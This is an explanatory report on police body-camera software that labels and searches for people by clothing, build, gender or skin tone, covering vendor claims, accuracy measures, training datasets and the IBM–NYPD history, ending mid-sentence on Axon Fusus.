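# Body-camera video analytics that label people: what they claim, how accurate they are and what limits police use

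## Body cameras, video analysis and labels for people

Police officers wear body cameras on their uniforms to record encounters with the public. Software can search the recordings for people who match a description. If an investigator types "a man in a red hoodie with a backpack", the software returns stills of people who may fit, each linked to the point in the video where that person appears. The search doesn't return names or require a list of known faces.

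Axon, the largest US supplier of body cameras, sells a video search feature called Attribute Search. The company's *Detailed Use Case Description* gives "black hoodie" and "purple backpack" as sample queries. The software ranks its results and gives each a confidence score. Axon limits the feature to "objective clothing and accessory attributes", so hoodies and backpacks fall within its stated scope but the word "man" does not. Another Axon product, AI People Search, accepts queries like "tall white male seen near the park", according to its own *Detailed Use Case Description*, but it searches written police records, not video.

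### The cameras and their footage

The New York Police Department (NYPD) runs the largest US body-camera programme, with more than 29,500 wearers. Its policy *Body Worn Cameras* (2026) describes how officers use the cameras. Once switched on, the camera records silent video in a continuous 60-second loop. When the officer presses the record button, the camera saves the preceding minute, then records video and sound until the officer stops it. At the end of the shift, the officer puts the camera in a dock that uploads the recordings to cloud storage.

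The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 47% of US law enforcement agencies had acquired body cameras in 2016. *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (Dolly, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share was 62% by 2020, and over 90% among large police departments. According to the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing research organisation, 82% of police departments had them in 2023, CBS News reported in *Do body cameras improve policing?*

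In the newest survey, conducted in the first half of 2025, Henry, Rojek and colleagues (2026, *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras*) found cameras at an even higher share of agencies, 91.6% of the 699 that replied. Only 28% of the agencies they contacted replied, and they warn that those with cameras may have been more likely to do so. Large agencies were also overrepresented, but 84.6% of respondents with ten officers or fewer had cameras.

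Nobody watches most of what these cameras record, because there is too much for staff to keep up with. ProPublica reported in early 2024 that Axon's archive had grown from around 6 terabytes in 2016 to more than 100 petabytes, enough for over 5,000 years of high-definition video. *Video Analysis for Body-worn Cameras in Law Enforcement* (2016) gives an early estimate of about three hours of video per officer per day. At that rate, a hundred officers would record 300 hours a day, and nearly forty reviewers would each need a full shift to watch it all without pausing. Reviewers also pause, rewind and take notes, so an hour of footage can take well over an hour to review, as R Street Institute's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* points out.

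Departments therefore review footage after a complaint, before a trial, or by sampling. NYPD sergeants check a selection of their officers' recordings each month. At the St. Paul Police Department (2026) in Minnesota, a committee meets twice a month to review randomly chosen videos. *Most police body camera footage goes unseen; AI is changing that* (MPR News, 2023) reports an estimate from Anthony Tassone, co-founder of the body-camera review software company Truleo, that most departments review less than 1 percent of their videos. This is a vendor's estimate, but nothing in the other accounts makes it implausible.

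AI programs for reviewing footage are meant to close the gap, but few agencies had adopted one by 2025. In the survey by Henry and colleagues, 13.6% of agencies with cameras had explored such programs, and 20 agencies had adopted one.

### Four functions that are easy to confuse

Facial recognition compares a face with a gallery of known people's faces to establish or check a person's identity. Its output is a name or a shortlist of names. The NYPD states that its body cameras do not use facial recognition or any video analytics, but an investigator may submit a still from a recording to the department's separate facial recognition process. Police in Edmonton, Canada, tested body cameras with built-in face matching.

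Attribute detection gives a person in an image a label such as "backpack" or "male" without identifying them. The software must first find the human forms in the frame, which Axon does with object detection. A single label may fit hundreds of people in the same archive.

Re-identification means judging that the same person appears in different clips, whether or not that person's name is known. It can be based on attributes. Veritone, a US software company, sells a tool called Track that follows people by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories. Body-camera footage can make it easy to name an unnamed person, because people tell officers their names and hand over their driving licences. If one clip in a linked series records this, the name can be applied to the person in every other clip without any software comparing faces.

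Event detection labels a stretch of time by what happens in it, such as someone drawing a gun or an officer handcuffing someone. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability on public body-camera videos, with police and civilian actions labeled second by second. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, the best of 12 general-purpose models correctly identified what was happening in a one-minute clip about 77% of the time, and the worst 11%. The models the article names date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers tested no commercial police product.

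Many of the event detectors that police already buy work mainly from sound. The Policing Project, a research centre on police accountability, explains in *Rethinking Response Part Two* that such software typically turns speech into text, searches it for key words and phrases, and flags moments when an officer swore or threatened force. This software usually analyses the officer's conduct, whereas attribute search looks for members of the public.

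Good performance on one of these functions is poor evidence of good performance on another. Axis, a maker of network cameras, tells users of its free-text video search that "a person in a red sweater" is a good query, but that searches for falling, running or stealing can fail. The search model processes still images cropped around each object, which don't provide enough context to identify an action. A vendor's assurance that a product does not use facial recognition rules out only one of the four functions.

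### What would make a label true

Researchers who build attribute software tend to keep all the labels in one list. *Open-Attribute Person Retrieval* (2025) describes a vocabulary of 65 pedestrian attributes in ten groups, including gender, age, hair, bags and upper clothing. The software marks each attribute as present or absent. But settling a dispute over whether a label is correct would take one of four very different kinds of fact, depending on the label.

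A hat or a bag is a visible object. Anyone at the scene could have checked whether the person was carrying a backpack, so everyone agrees on what counts as an error. The software can still be wrong, because a torso can hide a bag and street lighting can make a brown jacket look red.

Height, build and hair are part of bodily appearance. A tape measure can determine height, but somebody has to choose the cut-offs for "tall" and "heavy build". A camera on an officer's chest records only how tall a person looks from that angle and distance. Skin tone is also part of bodily appearance, since an instrument can measure skin colour.

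Race and gender are social categories, and measuring a body cannot determine them. They depend on how people describe themselves, how others see them, or what an official form records, and these can differ. Software can assess only appearance. *Real-time pedestrian attribute recognition with YOLOv8 and ResNet18* (2026), a study of software for labelling pedestrians, cautions that gender and age labels drawn from clothing, body shape or low-resolution images "should not be treated as verified identity facts". A birth certificate can establish someone's age, but the software estimates only how old they look.

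Anger and intent are inner states. Whether a person is angry is a matter of fact, but the camera records only a face, a voice and some movement, and a raised voice may come from fear, deafness or a noisy street. Axis lists "angry-looking man" among the queries its search handles less well. Judgements about how people treat one another add a further difficulty. Dolly and colleagues developed software that scores how far officers show qualities such as respect and neutrality. They expect the "ground truth" about respect to vary with the judge's social position, so they checked the software's scores separately against those of community members, academics and police supervisors.

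To measure a system's accuracy, someone must first decide which labels are correct. For race or anger, that usually means asking annotators what they see. A high score then shows that the software's labels match those of the annotators, who may be wrong about the person.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a department's archive contains 10,020 appearances by people, and in 20 of them the person is wearing a red hoodie and a backpack. The software finds 16 of the 20 and wrongly returns 1% of the other 10,000.

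| | Red hoodie and backpack | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software returns it | 16 | 100 | 116 |
| Software passes over it | 4 | 9,900 | 9,904 |
| Total | 20 | 10,000 | 10,020 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the system finds, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of returned results that are correct, here 16 out of 116, or about 14%. The other 100 results are false positives. The base rate is the share of true cases among everyone examined, here 0.2%.

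Precision is low in the first case because few people in the archive match the description. If 2,000 people had matched, alongside the same 10,000 who did not, the same software would have returned 1,600 correct results and 100 wrong ones, a precision of 94%. Overall accuracy hides this problem, because in the first case the software classifies about 99% of all appearances correctly even though about six in seven of the results it returns are wrong.

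The 16 correct results are appearances by people in red hoodies with backpacks. At most one of those people is the man the investigator wants, so a result can be labeled accurately and still show the wrong person.

Published accuracy figures for real systems vary considerably by attribute. *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) reports about 81% precision and 78% recall for hats in a set of surveillance images, and nearly 98% on both measures for black hair, which is far more common in the set. Precision is 74% for backpacks but only 39% for sweaters, so an investigator who searched similar images for a sweater would get mostly wrong results.

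Most such software gives each result a score, and someone has to choose the minimum score that counts. Raising this threshold removes false positives but also loses true cases. The right setting depends on the task. When a department blurs faces before releasing a video, a single missed face can do harm, so recall matters most. An investigator looking through thumbnails can tolerate many wrong ones. When an officer is deciding whether to stop somebody, a false positive can lead the officer to stop the wrong person.

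In *OmniEye*, Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues (2026) measured the base rate and precision on real police video from Rochester, New York. Their system sorts 30-second stretches of footage into "Boring", "Could be interesting" and "Must absolutely watch", and scores how unusual each one is. Two trained annotators labelled 500 stretches without seeing the system's output. One thought 278 were worth reviewing, a base rate of 56%, and the other thought 59 were, a base rate of 12%. Precision also differed between annotators. The first agreed with the system on all 15 stretches in the top category, and the second agreed on 60% of them.

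The system helped to rank footage. Of the 25 stretches it scored highest, the first annotator judged 60% to be high priority, compared with 18% of the whole sample. But it was unsafe as a filter, because a reviewer who skipped everything marked "Boring" would have missed 147 of the 278 stretches that annotator judged high priority. The University of Michigan Institute for Social Research describes a comparable gain from language models run on NYPD recordings. With the models' help, reviewers could watch a quarter of the footage and find over half of the undocumented stops that manual audits had identified. That is about twice what they would find by chance, but it still misses up to half of those stops.

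### Stored footage and live alerts

The analysis described so far uses recordings that an officer has already docked and uploaded. Some newer cameras can also send video while the officer is still on the street, so the same analysis can run immediately and alert the officer. R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a deputy at a county fair during the search for a missing 15-year-old girl. The deputy's body camera announces a possible match with a red hoodie, brown hair and a height of 5-foot-4, and the match turns out to be correct.

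If 5,000 visitors to such a fair pass the cameras and the software wrongly flags 1% of them, deputies will receive about 50 false alerts and perhaps one true one. In R Street's scenario, the girl was last seen two counties away, so she may not be at the fair, in which case every alert would be wrong. The software would also flag any other girls with brown hair and red hoodies, whose labels would be correct even though they aren't the missing girl.

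An investigator at a desk usually knows that a crime has happened and roughly where and when. Narrowing the search to that place and time raises the base rate. The investigator also has time to play the clip, compare it with other evidence and discard it if necessary, whereas the deputy has only a few seconds, with the person standing in front of them.

Live use was rare when Henry and colleagues ran their survey, since only six of the 640 agencies with cameras reported that theirs could stream. Searches of stored video, unlike live alerts, can go back as far as the archive does. Henry and colleagues also asked agencies how long they would keep video of a routine traffic stop that ended in a written warning. Of those agencies, 58% said between a month and a year, and another 31% said longer, up to five years. The archives also include footage of bystanders who never dealt with the police,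 and a search by clothing or build covers them too.

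## How software turns footage into labels and searches

Software can search a large archive quickly because it does most of the processing before anyone enters a query. It detects the people in each recording, including bystanders, and stores a description of each one. When someone searches for a red hoodie, the software checks those descriptions instead of the video.

### From a frame to a stored label

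A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the software processes only a sample of them. At two frames a second, it processes 7,200 frames an hour, but it can miss a person who appears only briefly.

A detector then draws a rectangle around each person in a sampled frame. Veritone calls its detections "human-like objects". The software cuts out each rectangle and resizes this crop to a standard shape. *Rethinking of Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used crops 256 pixels high and 128 wide. Larger crops of 384 by 192 brought no improvement, because a distant surveillance camera captures too little detail for enlargement to help.

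Next, a tracker uses position and appearance to link crops that seem to show the same person from one frame to the next. The linked crops form a track. If two people cross paths, the tracker may join them into one track, and one person's backpack can end up in the other's description.

A neural network turns each crop, x, into a list of numbers called features, f(x). El Mir (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Optimization Dynamics and Sparsity Boundaries*, used a small network that produces 512 of them. No single number has to stand for "hat" or "sleeve". Training adjusts the whole list until it helps to predict the labels, and the software then uses the same list to score every attribute. For attribute k, the score is

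pₖ = sigmoid(wₖ · f(x) + bₖ)

Here wₖ is a list of weights, one per feature, learned separately for each attribute during training. The software multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, bₖ, to get a total, z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 1.2 becomes about 0.77, and −2 becomes about 0.12.

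Researchers call this multi-label classification, because one crop can score highly for a hat, a backpack and jeans at once. The scores do not have to add up to 1, so the formula also allows a crop to score highly for both long sleeves and short sleeves.

The software turns a score into a label by comparing it with a threshold, which Jia and colleagues set at 0.5 by default. It also has to combine the evidence from all the crops in a track, either by labeling each crop and counting the labels or by merging the scores before applying the threshold. Suppose a backpack is visible in three of ten crops, which score 0.9, while the other seven score 0.2. The average is 0.41, so at a threshold of 0.5 the software labels the person as having no backpack. If it uses the highest score instead, it labels the person as having one, but with this method a single bad crop can produce a false label.

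Ten crops of the same person are not ten independent observations, either. Some research datasets sample video at 15 frames a second, and Jia and colleagues point out that adjacent frames of the same pedestrian hardly differ. Software that mistakes a shadow for a bag in one frame will probably make the same mistake in the next.

Finally, the software stores the result with the time and the recording it came from. If it keeps the scores, an investigator can lower the threshold later to find more people. If it keeps only the labels, someone has to process the video again to find anyone who scored just below the threshold.

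The software answers a query by retrieving the tracks whose labels match or by ranking all tracks by their scores. Each added condition makes it more likely to miss the right person. If it finds 80% of red tops, 80% of hoods and 80% of backpacks, and the errors are independent, it finds only 51% of people wearing all three. In practice, a dim crop makes all three harder to see, so the errors overlap and the true figure is probably somewhat higher. Ranking also reduces the problem, because a person with one missed label can still appear further down the list.

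### Moving the threshold

Suppose the software scores 1,000 people for backpacks, and 50 of them are carrying one. The results at three thresholds might look like this:

| Threshold | Carriers found, of 50 | Others wrongly returned, of 950 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46 | 190 | 92% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 57 | 80% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 25 | 5 | 50% | 83% |

At a threshold of 0.3, the investigator misses four people with backpacks but has to look through 190 people without them. At 0.8, nearly all the results are correct, but the search misses half the people with backpacks. No threshold fixes both problems, because some people without backpacks score higher than some people with them. Only a better model or better footage can separate the two groups.

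A score of 0.9 can safely be read as a 90% chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against real results. Specker, Cormier and Beyerer (2022) warn in *UPAR* that overconfident models can give common attributes scores well above their actual accuracy.

Developers can make a similar trade during training by changing how heavily the model is penalised for missing an attribute. In El Mir's tests on 20 attributes, switching from a low penalty to a high one lowered average precision from 75% to 60% and raised average recall from 50% to 65%. A police department can change a threshold if the product offers the setting, but it cannot undo a choice the vendor made in training.

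### Where the right answers come from

The software is trained on image crops that people have labelled by eye. For UPAR, which combines four older datasets, Specker and colleagues had 16 paid annotators label the colours of clothing in 100,000 images. The annotators chose from eleven colours, an option for mixtures, and "other", which included beige.

Annotators labelled what they could see in each image, so the same coat could have one colour in sunlight and another in shadow. Other cases needed a rule, such as counting leggings as long lower-body clothing but not long boots. A model that follows these rules perfectly can still label a coat with a different colour from the one a witness remembers.

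Some datasets label each person instead of each image, which creates errors. Jia and colleagues describe a pedestrian in Market-1501, a dataset filmed outside a supermarket. All five images of the pedestrian are labeled "without backpack", but a backpack is visible in three of them.

Three dataset families dominate the research. PETA combines images from ten smaller collections. PA-100K comes from outdoor surveillance cameras, and its labels cover clothing, accessories and actions, according to *VLM-PAR* (2025). RAP comes from a shopping mall. *A Richly Annotated Dataset for Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2016) introduced it to study how recognition is affected by viewpoint, hidden body parts and similar conditions, which earlier datasets mostly did not account for. A newer dataset, MSP60K, covers eight kinds of place, including kitchens, a school and a ski resort. Jin, Wang and colleagues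 built it from surveillance and mobile-phone images and deliberately degraded a third of them (*Pedestrian Attribute Recognition*, 2024).

| Dataset | Images | Attributes | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETA | 19,000 | 61 yes-or-no labels and 4 with several options | Ten collections, indoors and outdoors |
| PA-100K | 100,000 | 26 | 598 outdoor surveillance cameras |
| RAP, first version | 41,585 | 69, plus viewpoint, occlusion and body parts | 26 cameras in a shopping mall |
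| RAP, second version | 84,928 | 72 | 25 indoor scenes |
| MSP60K | 60,122 | 57 | Eight kinds of place |

None of these datasets consists of police body-camera video. They contain demographic labels. PETA includes gender and age group, and MSP60K includes gender, age and body size. MSP60K's only gender label is "female", so the model can either mark a person as female or leave the label off. If a search tool built on the model offered "male" as an option, it would have to return everyone without the "female" label, including people whose cropped images were too unclear to score highly.

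The number of training examples varies greatly between attributes. *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* counts 31,437 images with black hair (about 94%) and 122 with bald heads (fewer than one in 250) among the 33,268 training images in RAP's first version. This is a problem for police searches, because an unusual attribute narrows a search far more than a common one.

Benchmark scores partly hide the problem because they leave out some attributes. The PETA dataset has more than 60, but researchers normally report results on only 35 because some of the others are too unevenly distributed. For the RAP dataset, they use 51 or 54 of 72.

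### Why plain accuracy misleads

Imagine a system that never reports a backpack. If 5% of people carry one, the system is right about the other 95%, so its plain accuracy is 95%. It is also useless. To catch this, researchers use mean accuracy, or mA:

mA = (1/M) Σ ½(TPₖ/Pₖ + TNₖ/Nₖ)

M is the number of attributes. For attribute k, Pₖ is the number of people who have it, and TPₖ is how many of them the system finds. Nₖ is the number who do not have it, and TNₖ is how many of those the system correctly marks as not having it. The formula averages the two success rates for each attribute, then averages the results over all attributes.

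If 50 of 1,000 people carry backpacks, a system that never reports a backpack is wrong about all 50 carriers and right about the other 950 people. Its mean accuracy across the two groups is ½(0 + 1), or 50%. A system that always reports a backpack also scores 50%, so 50% is the baseline for a system that cannot tell carriers from non-carriers.

With a threshold of 0.5, the system in the earlier example found 40 of the 50 carriers and wrongly returned 57 non-carriers. Its plain accuracy is 93.3%, lower than the useless system's, but its mean accuracy is 87%.

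El Mir found this gap in a real model, which had a plain accuracy of 98.4% but an average recall of only 58%. Neither that model nor any of three variants ever correctly identified sunglasses, dark shoes or white shoes. The variant with results for each attribute still had a plain accuracy of at least 99.99% on the attributes it never found. The combined dataset had fewer than 100 positive examples of each. Dark shoes are common in the street, so the shortage must come from the labels.

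Mean accuracy can also mislead, because it ignores the base rate. The earlier search for a red hoodie and a backpack would have a mean accuracy of 89.5%, as good as the best published results on some benchmarks, but only about 14% of its results were correct. To estimate how many wrong people its investigators will see, a department needs to know the search's precision at a realistic base rate.

These benchmarks also use ready-made crops, each centred on one person, so their scores don't account for people the detector missed or tracks the tracker mixed up. If a detector finds 90% of people and the attribute model then recognises 80% of those people's backpacks, the complete system finds 72% of all backpacks.

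### New people and new places

For years the standard tests were easier than real use. Jia and colleagues found that 57.7% of PETA's test images showed people who also appeared in its training images, often in the same clothes and almost the same pose. When they split the dataset again so that no person appeared in both the training and test images, their baseline model's mean accuracy fell from 84.4% to 71.6%.

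Newer models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. *ReSAGE-PAR* (Ayuso-Albizu, Carballeira and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make extra training pictures and automatically checked whether each one matched its description. With these pictures added to its training data, PromptPAR, a model built on a vision-language model, reached 89.0% on the original PETA test and 80.9% on the version with unfamiliar people.

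On the second version of RAP, the same model's score fell much less, from 85.9% to 83.5%. Jia and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2021 and offered a plausible explanation. RAP's pictures all come from one mall, so a new person still appears against a familiar background, whereas PETA combines ten collections, so separating the people also tends to separate the places. This suggests that unfamiliar places lower the score more than unfamiliar people do.

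MSP60K tests this directly by dividing its images in two ways. One division is random, so every kind of place appears in both training and testing. In the other, models train on images from construction sites, markets, kitchens, a school and a ski resort, then are tested on three outdoor settings that were not in the training data. *Pedestrian Attribute Recognition via Hierarchical Cross-Modality HyperGraph Learning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares 18 models, including the paper's own, KGPAR. All 18 had a mean accuracy 12 to 19 points lower in the new settings than in the random division.

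| Model and source | Dataset | Familiar people or places | Unfamiliar people or places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, Jia and colleagues | PETA | 84.4% | 71.6% (people) |
| PromptPAR with generated images, Ayuso-Albizu and colleagues | PETA | 89.0% | 80.9% (people) |
| PromptPAR with generated images, Ayuso-Albizu and colleagues | RAP, second version | 85.9% | 83.5% (people) |
| KGPAR, Wang and colleagues | MSP60K | 79.0% | 63.8% (places) |
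| LLM-PAR, Jin and colleagues | MSP60K | 80.1% | 66.3% (places) |

The fall is worse than it looks because a system that has learned nothing scores 50%. KGPAR beat that by 29 points in familiar places but by only 14 in new ones. For the average image from a new place, about a third of the labels KGPAR assigned were wrong, and it missed more than a quarter of the correct ones.

This is partly because models learn from the surroundings as well as from the person. Specker and colleagues report that random erasing, a common technique that blanks out part of each training image, improved results when the training and test images came from the same dataset but hurt results on other datasets. They suggest that when the blank patch covers a bag, the model learns to predict the bag from the irrelevant background, which works only while the background stays the same.

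Moving from a ski resort to a city street is an extreme change, and a vendor with footage from many cities may lose less accuracy. Varied training data helped when Specker and colleagues tested searches in which each query listed a full set of attributes. When models were trained on one dataset and tested on others, the top result was correct 15.7% of the time. Training on three datasets raised this to 23.4%. Those models date from 2022, and a police query usually lists fewer attributes, so the figures do not predict how often a current product succeeds.

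All these results come from research models, not police products, but the two are related. Veritone, for example, built its tracking tool on technology it bought in 2022 from Vision Semantics, a spin-off from Queen Mary University of London. A department could run the same kind of test by labelling a sample of its own footage and comparing the vendor's results with those labels.

### Menus and free text

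In older systems, the user picks attributes from a fixed list. Futurism reports that the menu in Veritone's Track has headings for accessories, body, face, footwear, gender, hair, and lower and upper clothing. The "Accessory" heading includes items such as a briefcase, a scarf or a shoulder bag. Because the list is finite, a vendor can test every item and publish the precision and recall for each.

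Text search lets users describe what they want to find instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. In June 2015, *Video Analysis for Body-worn Cameras in Law Enforcement* included in its ten-year timeline large-scale search of body-camera footage by natural language and example images. Free-text search is now on sale for other kinds of camera, including those made by Axis.

Many of these systems follow the design of CLIP, a vision-language model with two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, f(x), and the other turns a piece of text, t, into a list of the same length, g(t). Training on captioned images pushes the lists for a picture and its own caption closer together. To answer a query, the software computes

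similarity = f(x) · g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

for every stored crop and ranks the crops by the result. The bottom line of the formula removes the effect of the lists' lengths, so only their directions count.

This resembles the earlier formula, except that g(t) replaces the trained weights wₖ. Nobody has to collect labelled examples of guitar cases before an investigator can search for "a man with a guitar case", so nobody may ever have measured how well that search works. Good results for "backpack" are weak evidence that a search for "guitar case" will work, and even weaker evidence for "suspicious-looking man", which the software will also accept unless the vendor blocks it.

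A ranking always has a first result, even if nobody in the archive fits the description. Setting a minimum similarity score can exclude poor matches, but the right minimum may differ between queries. Ayuso-Albizu and colleagues note that CLIP's similarity scores favour broad matches over fine details, so a search for a grey coat with a small red badge may return grey coats without the badge. They compared several ways of scoring the match between text and low-resolution pictures of pedestrians, and found that a method based on another model, BLIP, was more reliable.

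Jin and colleagues tested a general vision-language model, MiniGPT-4, without training it on their pedestrian images. It described each picture, and a second model turned the description into labels. Mean accuracy was 56.9% on the random split of MSP60K and 52.2% on images from the unseen places, barely better than a model that had learned nothing. Some descriptions were fluent but wrong about the clothes. MiniGPT-4 is far behind current models, and the step from description to labels may have added errors, so the result is a poor guide to products sold in 2026. Those products need their own tests, using the kinds of queries that investigators type.

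A fixed list also makes results easier to explain. The software can show that a person scored 0.9 for "hat" and 0.3 for "backpack", so the investigator knows what to check. A single similarity score does not show which words in the query matched.

### Attributes that the menu leaves out

A vendor can remove "skin tone" from the menu by deleting one set of weights, wₖ, and one constant, bₖ. This leaves the features, f(x), unchanged. The network computes them from all the pixels in the crop, including those of the face and hands, so they can vary with skin tone even if the software never had a label for it.

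Training a network for re-identification brings together the features of image crops that show the same person and separates those of different people, so the features are likely to retain any information that helps with this. Skin tone helps because it stays much the same when someone takes off a jacket. A Veritone product page calls its method "confidence-based similarity detection", and a company spokesperson quoted in the AI Incident Database confirmed that Track uses skin tone to tell people apart but does not let users search for it.

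Researchers can check for hidden information with a probe. They take the features from a trained network and train a simple classifier to predict known labels for an attribute from them. If the classifier works on people who were not in its training data, the features contain information about the attribute. *AttriBE* (2026) applies this idea to networks that recognise people by their bodies. It cites earlier work in which the features of face-recognition networks clustered by gender, although nobody had trained the networks to label gender.

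A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the system uses it. To test whether it does, an evaluator could change only the skin tone in a set of images and see whether the search results change. An investigator who selects one person and searches for similar people might get mostly people with the same skin tone, even without specifying skin tone in the search.

Skin colour can also affect clothing labels. Specker and colleagues warn that, in low-resolution images, a model might mistake a dark-skinned person in shorts for someone in long black leggings. They had not measured how often this happens.

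If a vendor has stored the features, it can later add an attribute that the search menu left out, such as skin tone. It would train a new wₖ on labelled examples and apply it to the whole archive, making footage recorded years earlier searchable by skin tone without processing the video again.

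## What vendors say their products can tell about a person

Most public information about these products comes from the companies that sell them. In manuals and product sheets, vendors usually list the labels the software can assign, while in press releases they are more likely to promise results, such as faster investigations. They usually don't give precision or recall in either. A menu entry for "female" or "Black" is good evidence that the software assigns that label, but not evidence of how accurately it does so.

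### IBM and the New York police cameras

IBM offered a feature that labeled people by skin tone, and developed it with footage from New York police cameras. The Intercept and the non-profit newsroom Type Investigations reconstructed this history from confidential IBM documents and interviews with people who built the software.

The NYPD wanted video analytics for a counterterrorism command centre in Lower Manhattan. IBM joined the project in 2007 as a subcontractor, and the department began connecting IBM's product to the centre in March 2010. The software saved stills of passers-by and labelled them with details such as clothing colour. In 2011 an NYPD official showed a television crew how it could pull up images of people in red shirts.

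By 2012 IBM's researchers were working on labels for faces and bodies. They used close-up images from cameras at subway turnstiles to refine searches by age, gender, hair colour, facial hair and skin tone. IBM licensed the software for 512 cameras, but the NYPD says it tested the analytics on fewer than fifty. The New Yorkers in the footage did not know about the work. IBM began selling some of the new search features in 2013.

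Rick Kjeldsen, an IBM researcher who worked on the NYPD programme from about 2009 to 2013, said the software needed large numbers of varied images to learn to handle changes in lighting and shadow. This is plausible because research models perform badly in places missing from their training data. The need for varied images also explains why access to a city's cameras was valuable to IBM apart from any fee.

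IBM later extended the product, Intelligent Video Analytics, to body cameras. It lists the ability to take in recorded video from "cameras in motion" as new in version 2.0. Type Investigations dates the release to 2017, but the installation files on IBM's download page are dated 15 December 2016. Users of this version could search body-camera video by "ethnicity" tags, including "Asian", "Black" and "White". They could also use facial recognition to compare faces in video with a watch list.

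IBM advertised the body-camera search directly to police. GovTech's *4 ways intelligent video analytics enhance body-worn cameras*, a promotional article for the IBM product, lists searches by hair length and colour, clothing type, colour and pattern, skin tone, height and weight. Weight is much harder to judge than the colour of a shirt, because it has to be inferred from a person's outline, which a winter coat can change considerably. The article nevertheless presents all the listed features as equally searchable.

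IBM published no error rates with these claims. On its page for version 2.0, it says only that the new people search "may provide more accurate results". A former NYPD technologist told Type Investigations that the software had trouble characterising people of colour in one study, and that "it's never 100 percent" accurate.

### Did the NYPD decline the feature?

The NYPD says it turned down searches by race or skin tone. According to Peter Donald, a department spokesperson, a handful of counterterrorism staff had access from the summer of 2012 to a pre-release version that included skin-tone search. He said they were only evaluating the software and had been told to test features such as clothing and eyeglasses but not skin tone. Donald said that searching near a crime scene for someone who matched a witness's description would have been neither illegal nor improper, but that the department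 wanted to avoid even the appearance of racial profiling by technology.

The NYPD stopped using IBM's analytics in 2016. Donald said that IBM offered an upgraded version that could search by ethnicity in 2016 or early 2017, and that the department rejected it because of that feature.

Kjeldsen called the department's account misleading. He said IBM would not have explored skin-tone search if the NYPD had said it did not want the feature. "No company is going to spend money where there's not customer interest," he told Type Investigations.

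Both accounts could be largely true. The department may have refused to use skin-tone search while supplying the cameras that IBM used to build it, and it acknowledges giving IBM video for development. IBM's documents also mention meetings where NYPD staff and IBM researchers reviewed work on the body searches at the turnstiles, so the department probably saw these searches before there was a finished test version.

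But Kjeldsen was inferring the department's interest from how companies usually behave, and Type Investigations cites no written request from the NYPD for skin-tone search. He also stopped working on the programme around 2013, so he is a weaker witness to what happened when IBM offered the ethnicity version.

At least one police force used the feature. A campus police captain at California State University, Northridge, confirmed that officers had filtered footage from the university's surveillance cameras by clothing colour, hair colour and skin tone. The campus police chief said a technology firm had helped sell her on the product by citing IBM's work with the NYPD.

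### What IBM withdrew

According to IBM, version 2.5 of the software updated its age-estimation models and let customers switch off selected attributes. This gave customers the decision about sensitive labels, which they could presumably switch back on.

On 23 April 2019, IBM announced that it was withdrawing Intelligent Video Analytics "from marketing" without a replacement, Type Investigations (2019) reported. This ended new sales but did not by itself remove the software from agencies that already had it. IBM also has support pages for a separate product, IBM Video Analytics, so it may not have left the video analytics business in 2019.

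In June 2020, IBM made a broader announcement, telling members of Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software, according to *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020). If "facial" also modifies "analysis", the announcement covers software that estimates age from a face but not software that looks for a red jacket.

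### Veritone Track

Veritone launched its people-tracking software in October 2022 under the name Tracker. Veritone said at the time that an investigator picks out a person in one video, and the software returns similar-looking people from that video and others for the investigator to review. The product, now called Track, also has the attribute menu described earlier. Veritone demonstrated it for MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) on footage including the January 6 riots and subway stations.

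The menu does not offer skin tone, but according to Veritone the matching still uses it to tell people apart.

Veritone's product page, *A better way to track persons and vehicles of interest*, advertises tracking "without using biometric data". Jon Gacek, who runs the company's public-sector business, told StateScoop (2024) that Track relies on attributes such as height, distinctive clothing or marks. Height and marks are physical traits that people can't change as they can clothing, so whether the claim is true depends on how the relevant law defines biometric data.

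Track had 400 customers in 2025, including state and local police departments and universities. US attorneys at the Department of Justice began using it for criminal investigations in August 2024. Customers can load video from police body cameras, drones and YouTube, as well as footage people send in from their doorbell cameras or phones. The customer count does not show how many agencies use Track to search body-camera video, or how often. Ryan Steelberg, Veritone's chief executive, said the number of attributes would keep growing.

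Steelberg also said in 2025 that Veritone was less than a year from running Track on live video. Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes* repeated the claim that May. There is no sign that Veritone has met that timeline. In July 2026, Intel's *AI-Driven Video Analysis for Investigative Workflows* (2026), a sheet promoting Track on Intel hardware, still described a tool for "recorded video", as did Intel's *VeritoneTrack*, a catalogue entry updated on 21 July. Veritone may have released a live version since then, or one that Intel does not promote.

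Veritone's earlier marketing was less clear on this point. In an October 2024 press release about vehicle tracking, the company said agencies could use Track for "near real-time surveillance during public gatherings or protests". Software that works on recordings could come close to this if someone kept uploading short clips, but most body-camera video would arrive only after the shift. The claim also fits poorly with Gacek's 2025 description of Track as a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of videos, not a general surveillance tool.

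The product page promises "accurate timelines", and the 2024 release promises greater speed and accuracy, but neither gives a figure for precision or recall. Low precision would be especially harmful in a timeline, because one wrong match can place someone at a location they never visited.

### Axon Fusus

Axon's Attribute Search covers only clothing and accessories, but Fusus, its system for showing live video from many cameras in one display, also labels gender.

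The 2025 product sheet from Axon lists what Fusus can record about a person once it has detected one:

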